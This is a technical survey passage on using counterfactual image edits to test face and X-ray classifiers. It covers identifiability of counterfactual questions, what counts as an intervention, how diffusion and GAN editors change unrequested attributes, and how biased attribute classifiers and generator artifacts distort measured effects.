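There is an obvious objection. A tester who has the trained classifier can run it on any picture, and would soon find out whether it responds to smiles or glints. This is true, but the proof already allows for it. It breaks the unknown quantity into two factors:

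P(ŷ_{w′}, x) = Σ_{x′} P(ŷ_{x′}) × P(x′_{w′}, x)

Here x is the original picture, w′ is the new value of the attribute, and the sum runs over every possible counterfactual picture x′. P(ŷ_{x′}) is the classifier's output on x′, which the tester can get by running the classifier. P(x′_{w′}, x) is the probability that the original is x and that setting the attribute to w′ would have turned it into x′. Observational data don't determine this probability.

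Suppose the tester in the studio knows that the classifier responds to glints in people's eyes, but not what causes them. If the lamp causes them, the man would still have a glint without his smile, and the classifier's output would stay the same. If smiling causes them, the glint would disappear and the output would change. The tester can make both pictures and correctly find the classifier's output for each. But if smiles and glints always go together in the photographs, the tester can't tell from them which picture is the counterfactual.

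### Classifiers that use named attributes

A classifier that uses only named attributes ignores the glint, but high cheekbones cause a similar problem. Hwang and colleagues use the same probabilities as the worked example above, with high cheekbones on 60% of smiling faces and 30% of unsmiling ones. Their classifier calls a face attractive if it has a smile, high cheekbones or both. They ask what it would output for a smiling man with high cheekbones if he had not smiled. That depends on whether his cheekbones would have stayed high, and two sets of equations that fit the data give different answers:

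- **0.3**, if a person's cheekbones when smiling tell us nothing about their cheekbones when not smiling.
- **0.5**, if smiling never lowers anyone's cheekbones. The 30% of people who have high cheekbones anyway are then half of the 60% who have them when smiling.

The data also allow other answers: if nothing else affects both smiling and cheekbones, every value from 0 to 0.5 is possible. As Bjøru and colleagues note, the most general kind of partly specified causal model gives an interval guaranteed to contain the true probability. Assuming that smiling never lowers the cheekbones would narrow the interval here to the single value 0.5. This assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowledge of faces rather than from the labels.

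The two sets of equations do agree on the average. Under either, the classifier would call 30% of people attractive if nobody smiled. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, ask a weaker question. They learn a causal graph over named features and a classifier's outputs, allowing for unmeasured causes. The graph may show which features are possible causes of the output and which may only share a cause with it.

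### Which questions can a classifier answer?

The cheekbones are a problem because they respond to the smile. Hwang and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of problem for classifiers that use named attributes. If a classifier uses the attributes T, the data settle what it would do after a change to the attributes W if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) is the set of attributes that are not descendants of anything in W. In words, the change must either set each attribute that the classifier uses or have no effect on it.

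A classifier that uses smiling and sex meets this condition for a change of smile. The answer is then

P(Ŷ_{S=0} | x) = Σ_{s,f} P(Ŷ | S = 0, f) × P(s, f | x)

where s is whether the person smiles and f is the person's sex. The tester estimates both from the photograph, replaces the smile with its new value, and runs the rest of the classifier. This requires a list of what smiling affects but not a full causal graph. The classifier can also use age, hair colour and anything else that smiling doesn't affect.

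A classifier that uses smiling, sex and cheekbones fails the condition if the tester changes only the smile, but meets it if the tester also sets the cheekbones. The paper's list of questions for this classifier omits the second case, but the result follows from the theorem. So for a single face, the data can settle the direct effect of a smile on the classifier's output but not the total effect.

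Each additional attribute can make the predictions more accurate, but it may reduce the number of questions that the data can settle, and never increases it. Hwang and colleagues tested this on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, some with a bar across the top. Whether the digit is high (5 to 9) or low affects whether there is a bar, and is correlated with the digit's colour. The label depends on all three attributes, and the researchers flipped 10% of labels at random. The table gives the highest accuracy that the published equations allow for each set of attributes.

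| Attributes used | Highest possible accuracy | Do the data settle the effect of changing the digit? |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour and bar | 90% | No |
| Digit and colour | 85% | Yes |
| Digit and bar | 73% | No |
| Digit | 69% | Yes |

The most accurate trained classifier used all three attributes, but the estimate of how it would respond to a changed digit had a large error. For a change of colour, which affects neither of the other attributes, the estimates were correct for all four classifiers. In a second experiment, the bar affected the colour. The estimate of what would happen without the bar was correct for a classifier that used only the bar, but far off for one that also used the colour.

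The CelebA experiment is less convincing. A classifier using smiling and sex always gave a higher attractiveness score when the researchers switched the smile on, while classifiers that also used cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, often did not. The researchers think the consistent increase agrees with common sense. But the classifier's final stage was linear, so with only smiling and sex as inputs, adding a smile has to move the score in the same direction for every face. As in Goyal and colleagues' CelebA experiment, there are also no true counterfactuals to check the estimates against.

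All of this also assumes that the attribute detectors are accurate, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that detection errors carry over into the answer. Heidemann and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen. If the detector for sex relies partly on cheekbones, its output would change when the smile is removed, even though the person's sex stays the same. The classifier would then depend on a consequence of smiling that its list of attributes leaves out.

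### Actions in the world and interventions in a model

In a causal model, do(S = 0) replaces the equation for S with S = 0. A tester has to do something concrete, such as asking a person to stop smiling or telling an image editor to remove the smile. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) calls this an action and reserves "intervention" for the change to the model. An interpretation is a rule that specifies which actions count as which interventions.

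People often leave this rule unstated because they share an idea of what a proper experiment looks like. Leaving it unstated is less safe in new fields. For example, researchers could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a list of written principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that people have no shared intuition for deciding whether these are the same intervention.

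They illustrate the problem with a conversation between two people, Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average zero, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B. Her model is B = A + noise, but A = B/2 + noise would fit the data equally well. She proposes an experiment in which Omar sets B to 5. If she is right, A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. If B causes A instead, the mean of A will move to 2.5.

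| Omar's attempt | What he observes | Sofia's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B still varies, now with variance 7 | He didn't set B to 5 |
| 2 | B is always 5, and A is always 1 | He also intervened on A |
| 3 | B is always 5, and A is distributed as before | He did it correctly, so A causes B |

Her first response is fair, since B was not 5. The problem is her second response, where she rejects the attempt because A changed, even though the experiment was meant to find out whether A would change. Her prediction has become "if you set B to 5 without changing A, then A will not change", which is true whether A causes B or B causes A. Someone who believed that B causes A could do the same by dismissing the third attempt and waiting for one in which the mean of A moved to 2.5.

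### Why the usual definition is circular

Sofia is only applying the textbook definition, under which an intervention on B changes how B gets its value and leaves every other mechanism alone. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this definition into an interpretation, under which an action counts as a given intervention if it gives the chosen variables their intended distribution, leaves the other variables' dependence on their causes unchanged, and creates no dependence that the graph rules out. They show that an action meets these conditions exactly when its results match the model's prediction, so every model that fits the observational data passes every test.

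A different interpretation could avoid this, but only by giving up something that seems reasonable. They consider four requirements:

1. If an action's results match those of an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
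4. An action that creates a dependence the graph rules out doesn't count as any intervention.

They prove that any interpretation meeting all four requirements is the circular one, at least for actions that change the data. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d. By requirement 4, its results are compatible with the graph, so some intervention b in the model, perhaps on every variable at once, reproduces them exactly. If b is added to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by requirement 1 and still counts as d by requirement 3, so the model must predict the same results for b and d by requirement 2. The model's prediction for d therefore matches exactly what happened, which means an action can count as an intervention only if the model's prediction comes true.

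Dropping requirement 4 alone helps little, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables doesn't rule out any dependence. Sofia's graph is like this, so no experiment could refute it.

### Three ways to let a model fail

One alternative gives up requirement 1 and accepts only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate it with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their simplified example, a heart-disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL + noise. A researcher who records only total cholesterol and the score would fit a model in which one more unit of cholesterol raises the score by 0.5. But adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and adding one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Under the perfect-intervention rule, adding LDL counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, so the model is wrong.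 Under the circular rule, a defender of the model could reply that adding LDL also changed how heart disease depends on cholesterol, and would accept only actions such as adding half a unit of each kind, which raises the score by 0.5.

Another option is to give up requirement 2. An action then counts as setting B to 5 whenever it does so by changing how B gets its value, and any unexpected change elsewhere counts against the model. Under this rule, Omar's second attempt refutes both Sofia's model and the opposite model, which predicted a mean of 2.5 for A. The rule is strict, because a single action that unintentionally changes two things can refute a good model. Satisfying the conditions of an identifiability theorem doesn't prevent this, because those conditions concern the environments in the training data, and a later action may change two variables at once.

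A third rule accepts only the simplest action that achieves the intended change. In a study of how smoking affects the heart, it excludes volunteers who take up smoking and strenuous exercise together, because taking up smoking alone is simpler. But "simplest" is hard to define. In one example, a player can go to any of three positions on the left, two of which give +1 and one −1. A model fitted to random choices predicts that going left gives +1 two thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left-hand position at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, which always leads to the position that gives −1. The measure of simplicity therefore has to come from outside the model.

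### When an edit changes a second attribute

Suppose a tester tells an image editor to add a smile, and the new picture also has make-up. The tester can blame the editor for an off-target change or add an arrow from smiling to make-up to the graph. A tester who keeps only the edits that agree with the graph is doing what Sofia did. This can be a good way to collect pairs for testing a classifier if there is already strong evidence for the graph, but the pairs can't serve as further evidence for it. For example, the graph in *GLANCE* has no arrows from smiling to the cheeks or mouth, so a tester who trusted it would throw out every realistic smile as a bad edit and never discover the missing arrows.

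An intervention's result can contradict a correct causal graph if the intervention changes more than its target. For example, an image editor trained on photographs in which smiles and high cheekbones go together may also add a smile when asked for high cheekbones, which would wrongly suggest that cheekbones cause smiles. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which one variable causes another, but every available action changes both. They choose the changes so that the reversed graph predicts every result correctly and the true graph fails. Evidence that smiling raises the cheeks should therefore come from photographs of the same people with and without a smile, not from an editor.

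A test involves a classifier, an editor and a graph, and a flaw in any of them could explain an unexpected result. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which one to test. The table uses the earlier example, in which adding a smile should raise the cheekbones in 30% of unsmiling faces and never add make-up.

| What the test is about | What to fix beforehand | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
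| The classifier | The graph, the editor and the rule for rejecting edits | The output changes by more than a stated limit on the accepted pairs |
| The editor | The graph and a way of measuring the other attributes | Make-up appears in more than a stated share of faces |
| The graph | Which actions count as making someone smile, whatever else changes | The cheekbones rise in clearly more or fewer than 30% of faces |

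The tester should also state whether the aim is to measure a direct or a total effect. When the test evaluates the classifier, the rule for rejecting edits must not use the classifier's output, or the tester could discard the pairs that reveal a fault. Reporting how many edits the rule rejected also helps, since a rule that rejects most of them may leave only unusual faces.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe neural networks as an exception to this ambiguity, because a network is itself a causal model with a known graph, and setting a unit's activation to a chosen number is an unambiguous intervention. The ambiguity returns when a researcher says that this changed the network's concept of smiling. If the output of a cheekbone probe changes too, the researcher has to decide whether the intervention altered two concepts or whether one depends on the other.

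## Do image generators change only the requested attribute?

A tester who wants to know how a classifier responds to a smile needs an editor that adds the smile, makes any other changes the smile would cause, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. Image generators have become much better at this since 2019, but they still make off-target changes, and adding a smile can also make a person look older. These changes are hard to measure because the usual scores depend on attribute classifiers trained on the same correlated photographs as the editor.

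### From latent directions to causal graphs

Early image editing programs often used a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. A second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the second network classifies as real. After training, a small change to the code usually makes a small change to the picture.

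Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used a GAN to test a smile classifier on CelebA faces. For each attribute, such as heavy make-up, they inferred the codes of 800 faces with the attribute and 800 without it. They then found the attribute's direction, d, with a linear classifier, as in TCAV. The edited face is

G(z + λd)

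where G is the generator, z is the original code, and λ, between −1 and 1, sets how much of the attribute to add or remove.

Smiling correlates with many attributes in CelebA, so Denton and colleagues made it equally common among faces with and without each attribute they modelled, and they balanced sex too. In the examples they inspected, the mouth then kept its expression while other attributes changed, but the make-up direction sometimes also altered the hair or removed a beard. Any change in the smile classifier's output could then have come from the make-up, the hair or the missing beard. They also warn against reading the directions causally. For example, their age direction changed hair colour, but the generator had learned only that age and hair colour are correlated.

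Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, added a causal graph. Their method, ImageCFGen, follows Pearl's three steps:

1. An encoder E turns the photograph x and its attribute labels a into a code, which stands for everything the labels leave out.
2. A structural causal model of the attributes works out the new labels, a′. If the tester makes a young person old, the hair may turn grey.
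3. The generator draws a picture from the old code and the new labels.

The encoder E encodes the photograph x with its attributes a, and the generator G uses that encoding and the changed attributes a′ to produce the counterfactual picture, G(E(x, a), a′). The encoder loses some detail, so Dash and colleagues compared the classifier's output on this picture with its output on a reconstruction, G(E(x, a), a), instead of on the original photograph. Both pictures then contain similar reconstruction errors. Goyal and colleagues had got some poor estimates by comparing generated pictures with originals.

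Dash and colleagues tested a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. They defined its bias under an edit as the share of faces whose label changes from "not attractive" to "attractive", minus the share whose label changes the other way. Editing faces to have black hair gave a bias of 0.018, and editing them to have both black hair and pale skin gave 0.158. They concluded that the classifier favours pale skin, which follows only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the classifier's output. In a human evaluation, people could not distinguish the counterfactuals from the reconstructions. This is evidence that the counterfactuals are realistic, but a realistic image can still contain unrequested changes. Dash and colleagues call the method an early prototype that depends on an accurate causal graph.

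### Diffusion models

Most new systems use diffusion models. Researchers add random noise to pictures and train a network, the denoiser, to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its labels. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. To edit a photograph, it runs this process in reverse with the original labels until it reaches a noise pattern, then generates a new picture from that pattern with the new labels. The noise pattern serves the same purpose as the code in ImageCFGen.

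Many diffusion models take written instructions instead of labels, so their edits can depend on the exact wording. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) tried an established method of editing faces by changing one word in a description. With one description of the original picture, "aged" made the face older but "old" did not. With another description, the reverse happened. One of the "old" edits also added glasses. *Causal-Adapter* therefore leaves the text-to-image model unchanged and attaches a smaller network that feeds it numerical attribute values. A causal model first determines which other attributes should change.

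### Measuring an edit without the right answer

Nobody has a photograph of the same person at the same instant with a different expression, so researchers score image editors indirectly. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derived three measures from properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let f(x, a, a′) be the editor's output for picture x with attributes a when the requested attributes are a′, and let d be a distance between pictures.

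- **Composition** is d(x, f(x, a, a)). A request for no change should return the original.
- **Reversibility** is d(x, f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a)). Making a change and then undoing it should return the original.
- **Effectiveness** compares the requested value of each attribute with the value that a classifier or a measuring program finds in f(x, a, a′).

Zero is the best score for the first two. Researchers can also repeat the request many times to let small errors build up.

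Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, added measures of realism and minimality. For realism they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard image network turns real and edited pictures into lists of features, and the distance compares the two sets' averages, m, and covariance matrices, C:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is better. Minimality means changing no more than necessary. The score for it, counterfactual latent divergence, is

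CLD = log(w₁ exp P(S_new ≤ δ) + w₂ exp P(S_old ≥ δ))

δ is the distance between the original and the edited picture in the code space of a separate network. S_new is the distance from the original to a real picture with the new attribute value, S_old is the distance from the original to a real picture with the old value, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The score is low when the edited picture is closer to the original than most pictures with the new value are, but further from it than most pictures with the old value.

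Every one of these measures can give a good score to a bad editor.

| Measure | What it compares | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | The original and the result of asking for no change | Anything that goes wrong only when an attribute changes |
| Reversibility | The original and the result of making and undoing a change | Make-up that always arrives and leaves with the smile |
| Effectiveness | The requested value and a classifier's estimate | Raised cheeks without a smile, if the classifier relies on cheeks |
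| Realism | The whole set of edited pictures and real pictures | A different, realistic person in each picture |
| Minimality | The size of the change and distances between real pictures | A change of the right size to the wrong attribute |

An editor that always returns the original photograph is useless, but it scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. It would also do well on realism, since its output consists of real photographs, but it would score poorly on effectiveness. Checking every labelled attribute would also catch the make-up in the table, but no score based on labels can detect changes to anything unlabelled.

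Good edits can also score badly. Melistas and colleagues left out reversibility because some changes can't be undone exactly. After a beard is removed, for example, its shape may not be recoverable from the clean-shaven face. The minimality score can penalize even a small, exact smile edit. The edited face should still be closer to the original than almost any other person's unsmiling face is, so P(S_old ≥ δ) is close to 1, its worst value.

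The composition test is stricter when it includes edits that actually change the image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests making two edits one after the other and checking that the result matches the image produced by making both at once. If adding glasses and then a smile gives a different face from adding both together, at least one result is wrong.

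### The 2024 benchmark and what came after

Melistas and colleagues compared three older kinds of generator on three datasets: the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Goyal and colleagues used; the hierarchical VAE (HVAE), which has several layers of codes instead of one; and a GAN with an encoder. All three relied on a causal graph that the researchers supplied.

The first dataset consists of handwritten digits in which stroke thickness affects brightness. When the researchers asked for a different digit, a classifier recognised the new digit in 97% of the HVAE's pictures, 78% of the VAE's and 45% of the GAN's. In the HVAE's pictures, changing the thickness also changed the brightness, but changing the brightness did not change the thickness, which matches the causal graph.

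The second dataset contains brain scans. For changes to the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, the HVAE's average error was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the VAE and 0.22 for the GAN. In one example where the requested change was smaller ventricles, the VAE left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them.

The third dataset was CelebA. In the more complex of its two graphs, age and gender affect whether a person has a beard or is bald. The next table also includes results from *Causal-Adapter*, which later ran the same test. The first four columns give the classifiers' F1 score for the attribute the researchers changed. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The composition column uses LPIPS, a distance that matches human perception better than pixel differences do.

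| Generator | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness | Composition (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 35.0 | 90.9 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 0.282 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
| HVAE | 65.4 | 94.9 | 44.1 | 61.1 | 0.122 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
| GAN | 41.3 | 98.2 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 0.276 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
| *Causal-Adapter* | 58.5 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 0.017 | 8.2 | 0.310 |

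*Causal-Adapter* preserves faces far better than the HVAE and produces much more realistic pictures, but the HVAE scores higher on age and baldness. Part of the HVAE's lead may come from how Melistas and colleagues trained it. On CelebA, it at first ignored the attribute labels. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) had already described how a generator can learn to reproduce pictures well without using their labels. Melistas and colleagues fixed this by training the HVAE further until attribute classifiers labelled its pictures with the requested attributes. *Causal-Adapter* reports that this produced artifacts biased towards the classifiers.

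The GAN had the best realism of the three older generators even though it changed people's identities and backgrounds. The minimality scores hardly differed, and the generator that preserved faces best had the worst score.

On a higher-quality version of CelebA, *Causal-Adapter* scored 94.2 for smile edits. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), an earlier diffusion method, scored 94.9, and the HVAE scored 75.3. But after adding the change and then removing it, *Causal-Adapter* came much closer to the original image, with an error of 0.028 against 0.183 for the earlier method. Current generators can therefore nearly always produce the requested smile, at least according to a classifier, and differ more in what else they change.

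Scores of this kind can favour edits that hold an attribute's consequences fixed. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a graph in which fluid around the lungs affects which view the X-ray shows. When the graph called for a new view, edits that changed the view and edits that kept it both scored 0.827 for effectiveness, but those that changed it scored worse on reversibility and fidelity. This is to be expected when testing for a total effect, because a correct edit must also change the attribute's consequences.

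### Why guidance exaggerates the other attributes

Diffusion models often follow new labels too weakly, so researchers strengthen the labels with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the denoiser makes one prediction with the labels c and one without them, written ∅. The method combines the two:

ε_guided = (1 − ω) ε(xₜ, ∅) + ω ε(xₜ, c)

Here xₜ is the partly denoised picture, ε is the predicted noise and ω is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 uses the labels without strengthening them. Larger weights make the model favour pictures in proportion to

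p(xₜ) × p(c | xₜ)^ω

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that the condition c contains all the labels, including those that should stay the same. If a tester adds a smile to a photograph of a man, c includes both "smiling" and "male", and the guidance weight strengthens both.

For example, suppose two candidate pictures have the same smile and are equally likely before the labels are applied. The face in the first has a 0.9 probability of being male, and the face in the second has a probability of 0.6. With a weight of 1, the "male" label makes the first picture 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely as the second. With a weight of 3, the ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4. The higher weight therefore makes the face more masculine, although nobody requested that change. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. In one of their examples,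 a strongly guided request for a smile also made the person look older and added glasses.

Correcting the causal graph would not prevent this, because a single weight still strengthens the label for sex even if the graph correctly shows that smiling doesn't affect sex.

Factored guidance, the remedy that Xia and colleagues propose, splits the labels into two groups. The affected group, c_aff, contains the changed attribute and its descendants in the graph. The invariant group, c_inv, contains everything else. Each group has its own weight:

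ε_factored = ε(xₜ, ∅) + ω_aff [ε(xₜ, c_aff) − ε(xₜ, ∅)] + ω_inv [ε(xₜ, c_inv) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

The method blanks out the labels of one group when the denoiser evaluates the other. With a weight of 1.2 for the invariant group, the "male" label in the example would favour the first picture by a factor of 1.5^1.2, or about 1.6. The method works on a model that is already trained, but it needs three predictions at each step instead of two.

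### Intended and unintended changes on CelebA

Xia and colleagues measured these changes with the AUROC, the percentage chance that a classifier scores a random face with an attribute above a random face without it. The figures in brackets are percentage-point changes from the unguided model. The reversal error is the average pixel error after making and undoing the edit.

| Attribute changed | Guidance | Reversal error | Young | Male | Smiling |
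|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | None | 0.113 | 78.6 | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| Smiling | One weight (3.0) | 0.263 | 90.3 (+11.7) | 99.9 (+3.0) | 98.8 (+12.3) |
| Smiling | Factored (3.0 and 1.2) | 0.177 | 77.6 (−1.0) | 95.4 (−1.5) | 99.6 (+13.1) |
| Male | None | 0.115 | 79.8 | 91.8 | 86.6 |
| Male | One weight (3.0) | 0.267 | 90.2 (+10.4) | 99.2 (+7.4) | 98.2 (+11.6) |
| Male | Factored (3.0 and 1.2) | 0.188 | 75.9 (−3.9) | 99.7 (+7.9) | 87.4 (+0.8) |
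| Young | None | 0.115 | 62.3 | 95.7 | 87.5 |
| Young | One weight (3.0) | 0.261 | 77.7 (+15.4) | 99.9 (+4.2) | 98.5 (+11.0) |
| Young | Factored (3.0 and 1.2) | 0.188 | 87.6 (+25.3) | 90.0 (−5.7) | 86.7 (−0.8) |

With a single weight, asking for a smile changed the score for age almost as much as the score for smiling. Factored guidance made the requested change slightly larger and nearly eliminated the change in age. Factored guidance also helped on chest X-rays, where changing the patient's sex raised the average score for the other attributes by 10.7 points with a single weight, 9.0 with the HVAE and 0.6 with factored guidance. The score for sex rose by 7.4 to 7.6 points with all three methods.

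Factored guidance still changes attributes it wasn't asked to change, sometimes lowering their scores instead of raising them. When it changed age, the score for sex fell by 5.7 points, so men and women became harder to tell apart. When it changed sex with weights of 2.5 and 1.2, the score for age fell by 3.6 points in one of the paper's tables and by 8.7 in another. The aim is for other attributes not to change at all, so an off-target change of +0.4 is better than one of −1.5. Xia and colleagues would rank these the other way round, because they treat lower off-target figures as better when comparing their method with others.

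The unguided model is also an imperfect baseline. On real photographs, the classifiers' AUROC is 97.4 for smiling, 99.2 for sex and 82.8 for age. After a correct smile edit, the age score should therefore be about 82.8, though this is a rough guide because Xia and colleagues tested the edits on a balanced selection of 1,000 faces. The single weight gave 90.3 and factored guidance gave 77.6, which suggests that the first exaggerated age and the second made it slightly less distinct. For sex, the single weight's 99.9 is closer to the real-photograph figure than factored guidance's 95.4.

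The method also depends on putting each attribute in the right group. Xia and colleagues treated smiling, sex and youth as independent, although sex and youth have a correlation of −0.33 in the data, which they attribute to how the dataset came about. Their derivation assumes that the two groups are independent given the noisy picture, and they advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group. This works for smiling and cheekbones, because changing the smile should also change the cheekbones. But smiling is also correlated with make-up, which a valid smile edit leaves unchanged. Putting smiling and make-up in the same group would strengthen both labels again, and separating them would violate the independence assumption. An attribute that the model had no label for, such as glasses in this experiment, belongs to neither group.

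### When the judge relies on the wrong attribute

All these effectiveness figures come from attribute classifiers. Melistas and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the classifiers work as desired, and Monteiro and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn a shortcut when attributes are confounded.

Suppose that 95% of smiling faces and 5% of unsmiling ones have high cheekbones. A "smile" classifier that looks only at cheekbones will label about 95% of ordinary photographs correctly. Suppose we then use it to score two image editors that are meant to add a smile to unsmiling faces with low cheekbones. The first editor raises the cheekbones and leaves the mouth alone, and the classifier labels every result as smiling. The second adds a smile and holds the cheekbones fixed, which is the right edit for measuring a direct effect, but the classifier labels every result as unsmiling. The first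 editor therefore scores higher, even though only the second made the requested change.

An edit can move a classifier's output towards the requested label without changing the requested attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a face that was meant to change from "not smiling" to "smiling". The altered picture has a stronger watermark and the same mouth, but the change still moved the classifier's output towards "smiling".

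The beard edits in *Causal-Adapter* may show the opposite error. Under its graph, adding a beard to a woman should not change her gender. After beard edits to a sample of 400 faces, the F1 score for gender was 74.5, compared with at least 91 after any other edit. But CelebA contains few if any bearded women, so a gender classifier trained on it could well label a perfect edit as a man. The editor may also be partly responsible, since *Causal-Adapter*'s basic version did add masculine features along with the beard. The HVAE scored 99.4 for gender after beard edits in the main benchmark but only 44.1 for the beards themselves, and gender is easier to preserve when an editor often fails to add the beard.

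Rare attributes such as baldness cause further problems. In the benchmark, the F1 score for baldness after an age edit was about 2 out of 100 for all three older generators, which Melistas and colleagues attribute to the small number of bald people in the training data. In *Causal-Adapter*'s sample of 400 faces, the corresponding scores for different versions of the system include 50, 66.7, 80 and 100. These simple fractions suggest that the scores depend on only a few bald faces, so a single picture could change them a lot.

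Melistas and colleagues trained the HVAE with one set of classifiers and scored it with another, so the model can't score well just by fitting the quirks of the classifiers it was trained with. If both sets learned from the same photographs, however, both may rely on a correlated feature such as cheekbones, and using a second set won't necessarily help.

### Finding or training a better judge

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in the judge's training data. Monteiro and colleagues do this by resampling. They draw a value for each attribute independently, according to how common that value is, and then pick a random photograph with those values. The resampled data follow

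P(x | a₁, a₂) × P(a₁) × P(a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two attributes and x is the picture.

In the cheekbone example, 1,000 photographs with equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces would include 25 smiling faces with low cheekbones and 25 unsmiling faces with high ones. After resampling, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data, and a classifier that looks only at cheekbones is right half the time. Retraining on these data therefore encourages the classifier to use the mouth. But resampling repeats the 50 unusual photographs many times, so a large network may memorise them. Like Heidemann and colleagues' reweighting, resampling can't help if a combination never occurs, and it can't balance an attribute that has no label. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* notes that most generators built on causal graphs similarly assume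 that there are no unobserved confounders, and that real data probably violate this assumption.

Balancing the test data is easier than balancing the training data because it takes fewer pictures. For one of its datasets, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) trains classifiers on CelebA photographs in which sex predicts blond hair 98% of the time. In the 1,000 test photographs, half the people of each sex are blond, so a classifier can't do well by relying on sex. Running an effectiveness judge on a test set like this before using the judge to score edits would show whether it also relies on a correlated attribute.

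Sometimes a measurement can replace the learned judge. For handwritten digits, Dash and colleagues used a fixed formula to measure the thickness and slant of the strokes. Faces have no such formula for a smile, but a tester can at least check where the picture changed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a mask M that is +1 where the relevant features are and −1 everywhere else. For an original x and an edited picture x̃, it accepts or rejects the edit according to the sign of

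⟨|x − x̃|, M⟩

which adds up the changes inside the marked region and subtracts those outside it. This would reject the stronger watermark. For a total effect, the mask would have to include the cheeks as well as the mouth, and an edit that raised only the cheeks could then pass. The same work also tries a judge trained on data without the artificial correlation, and lets people accept or reject edits themselves.

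Another approach tests whether the edited pictures are useful as training data. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) starts with chest X-rays in which sex and fluid around the lungs are artificially correlated. It uses each generator to rebalance the data with edited pictures, trains a diagnostic classifier on the result, and tests the classifier on real, unbiased X-rays. If the generator changes the patient's apparent sex whenever it adds fluid, the edited pictures will preserve the correlation and the classifier should do worse.

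This avoids using a biased classifier as the judge, but it measures how useful the generator is for training and can't verify any particular pair. The improvement could also come from having more images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* controls for a similar possibility by accepting and rejecting edits at random. If random selection improves the classifier as much as the judge's selection does, the improvement isn't due to the judge's choices.

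## How do generator artifacts distort the measured effect?

Even when an image editor changes only the smile, it can leave a blurred edge or an unusual skin texture. A language model that rewrites a review to make it more positive may also correct the spelling. These side effects of editing are called generator artifacts, and the model under test may respond to them. Only the edited version has the artifacts, so when a tester compares it with the original, any response to them becomes part of the measured effect.

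### The error in an edited input

Suppose x(1) and x(0) are a perfect counterfactual pair, one with the attribute and one without, and f gives the tested model's output. An editor can make only imperfect versions, x̃(1) and x̃(0). Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the error of a rewritten text as the difference that its imperfections make to the output:

e₁ = f(x̃(1)) − f(x(1))

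e₀ = f(x̃(0)) − f(x(0))

If the original lacks the attribute, the tester has x(0) and makes x̃(1). The measured difference is

f(x̃(1)) − f(x(0)) = [f(x(1)) − f(x(0))] + e₁

If the original has the attribute, the tester has x(1) and makes x̃(0), and the measured difference is

f(x(1)) − f(x̃(0)) = [f(x(1)) − f(x(0))] − e₀

The part in brackets is the true effect. Testing more pairs makes the average more precise but leaves the average error in it.

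In the earlier example, adding a smile raises a classifier's score by 0.49 on average. Suppose the editor also blurs every picture slightly, and the blur lowers the score by 0.1. Adding smiles then appears to raise the score by 0.39, and removing them appears to lower it by 0.59. A tester who edits equal numbers of faces in each direction still gets the correct average of 0.49.

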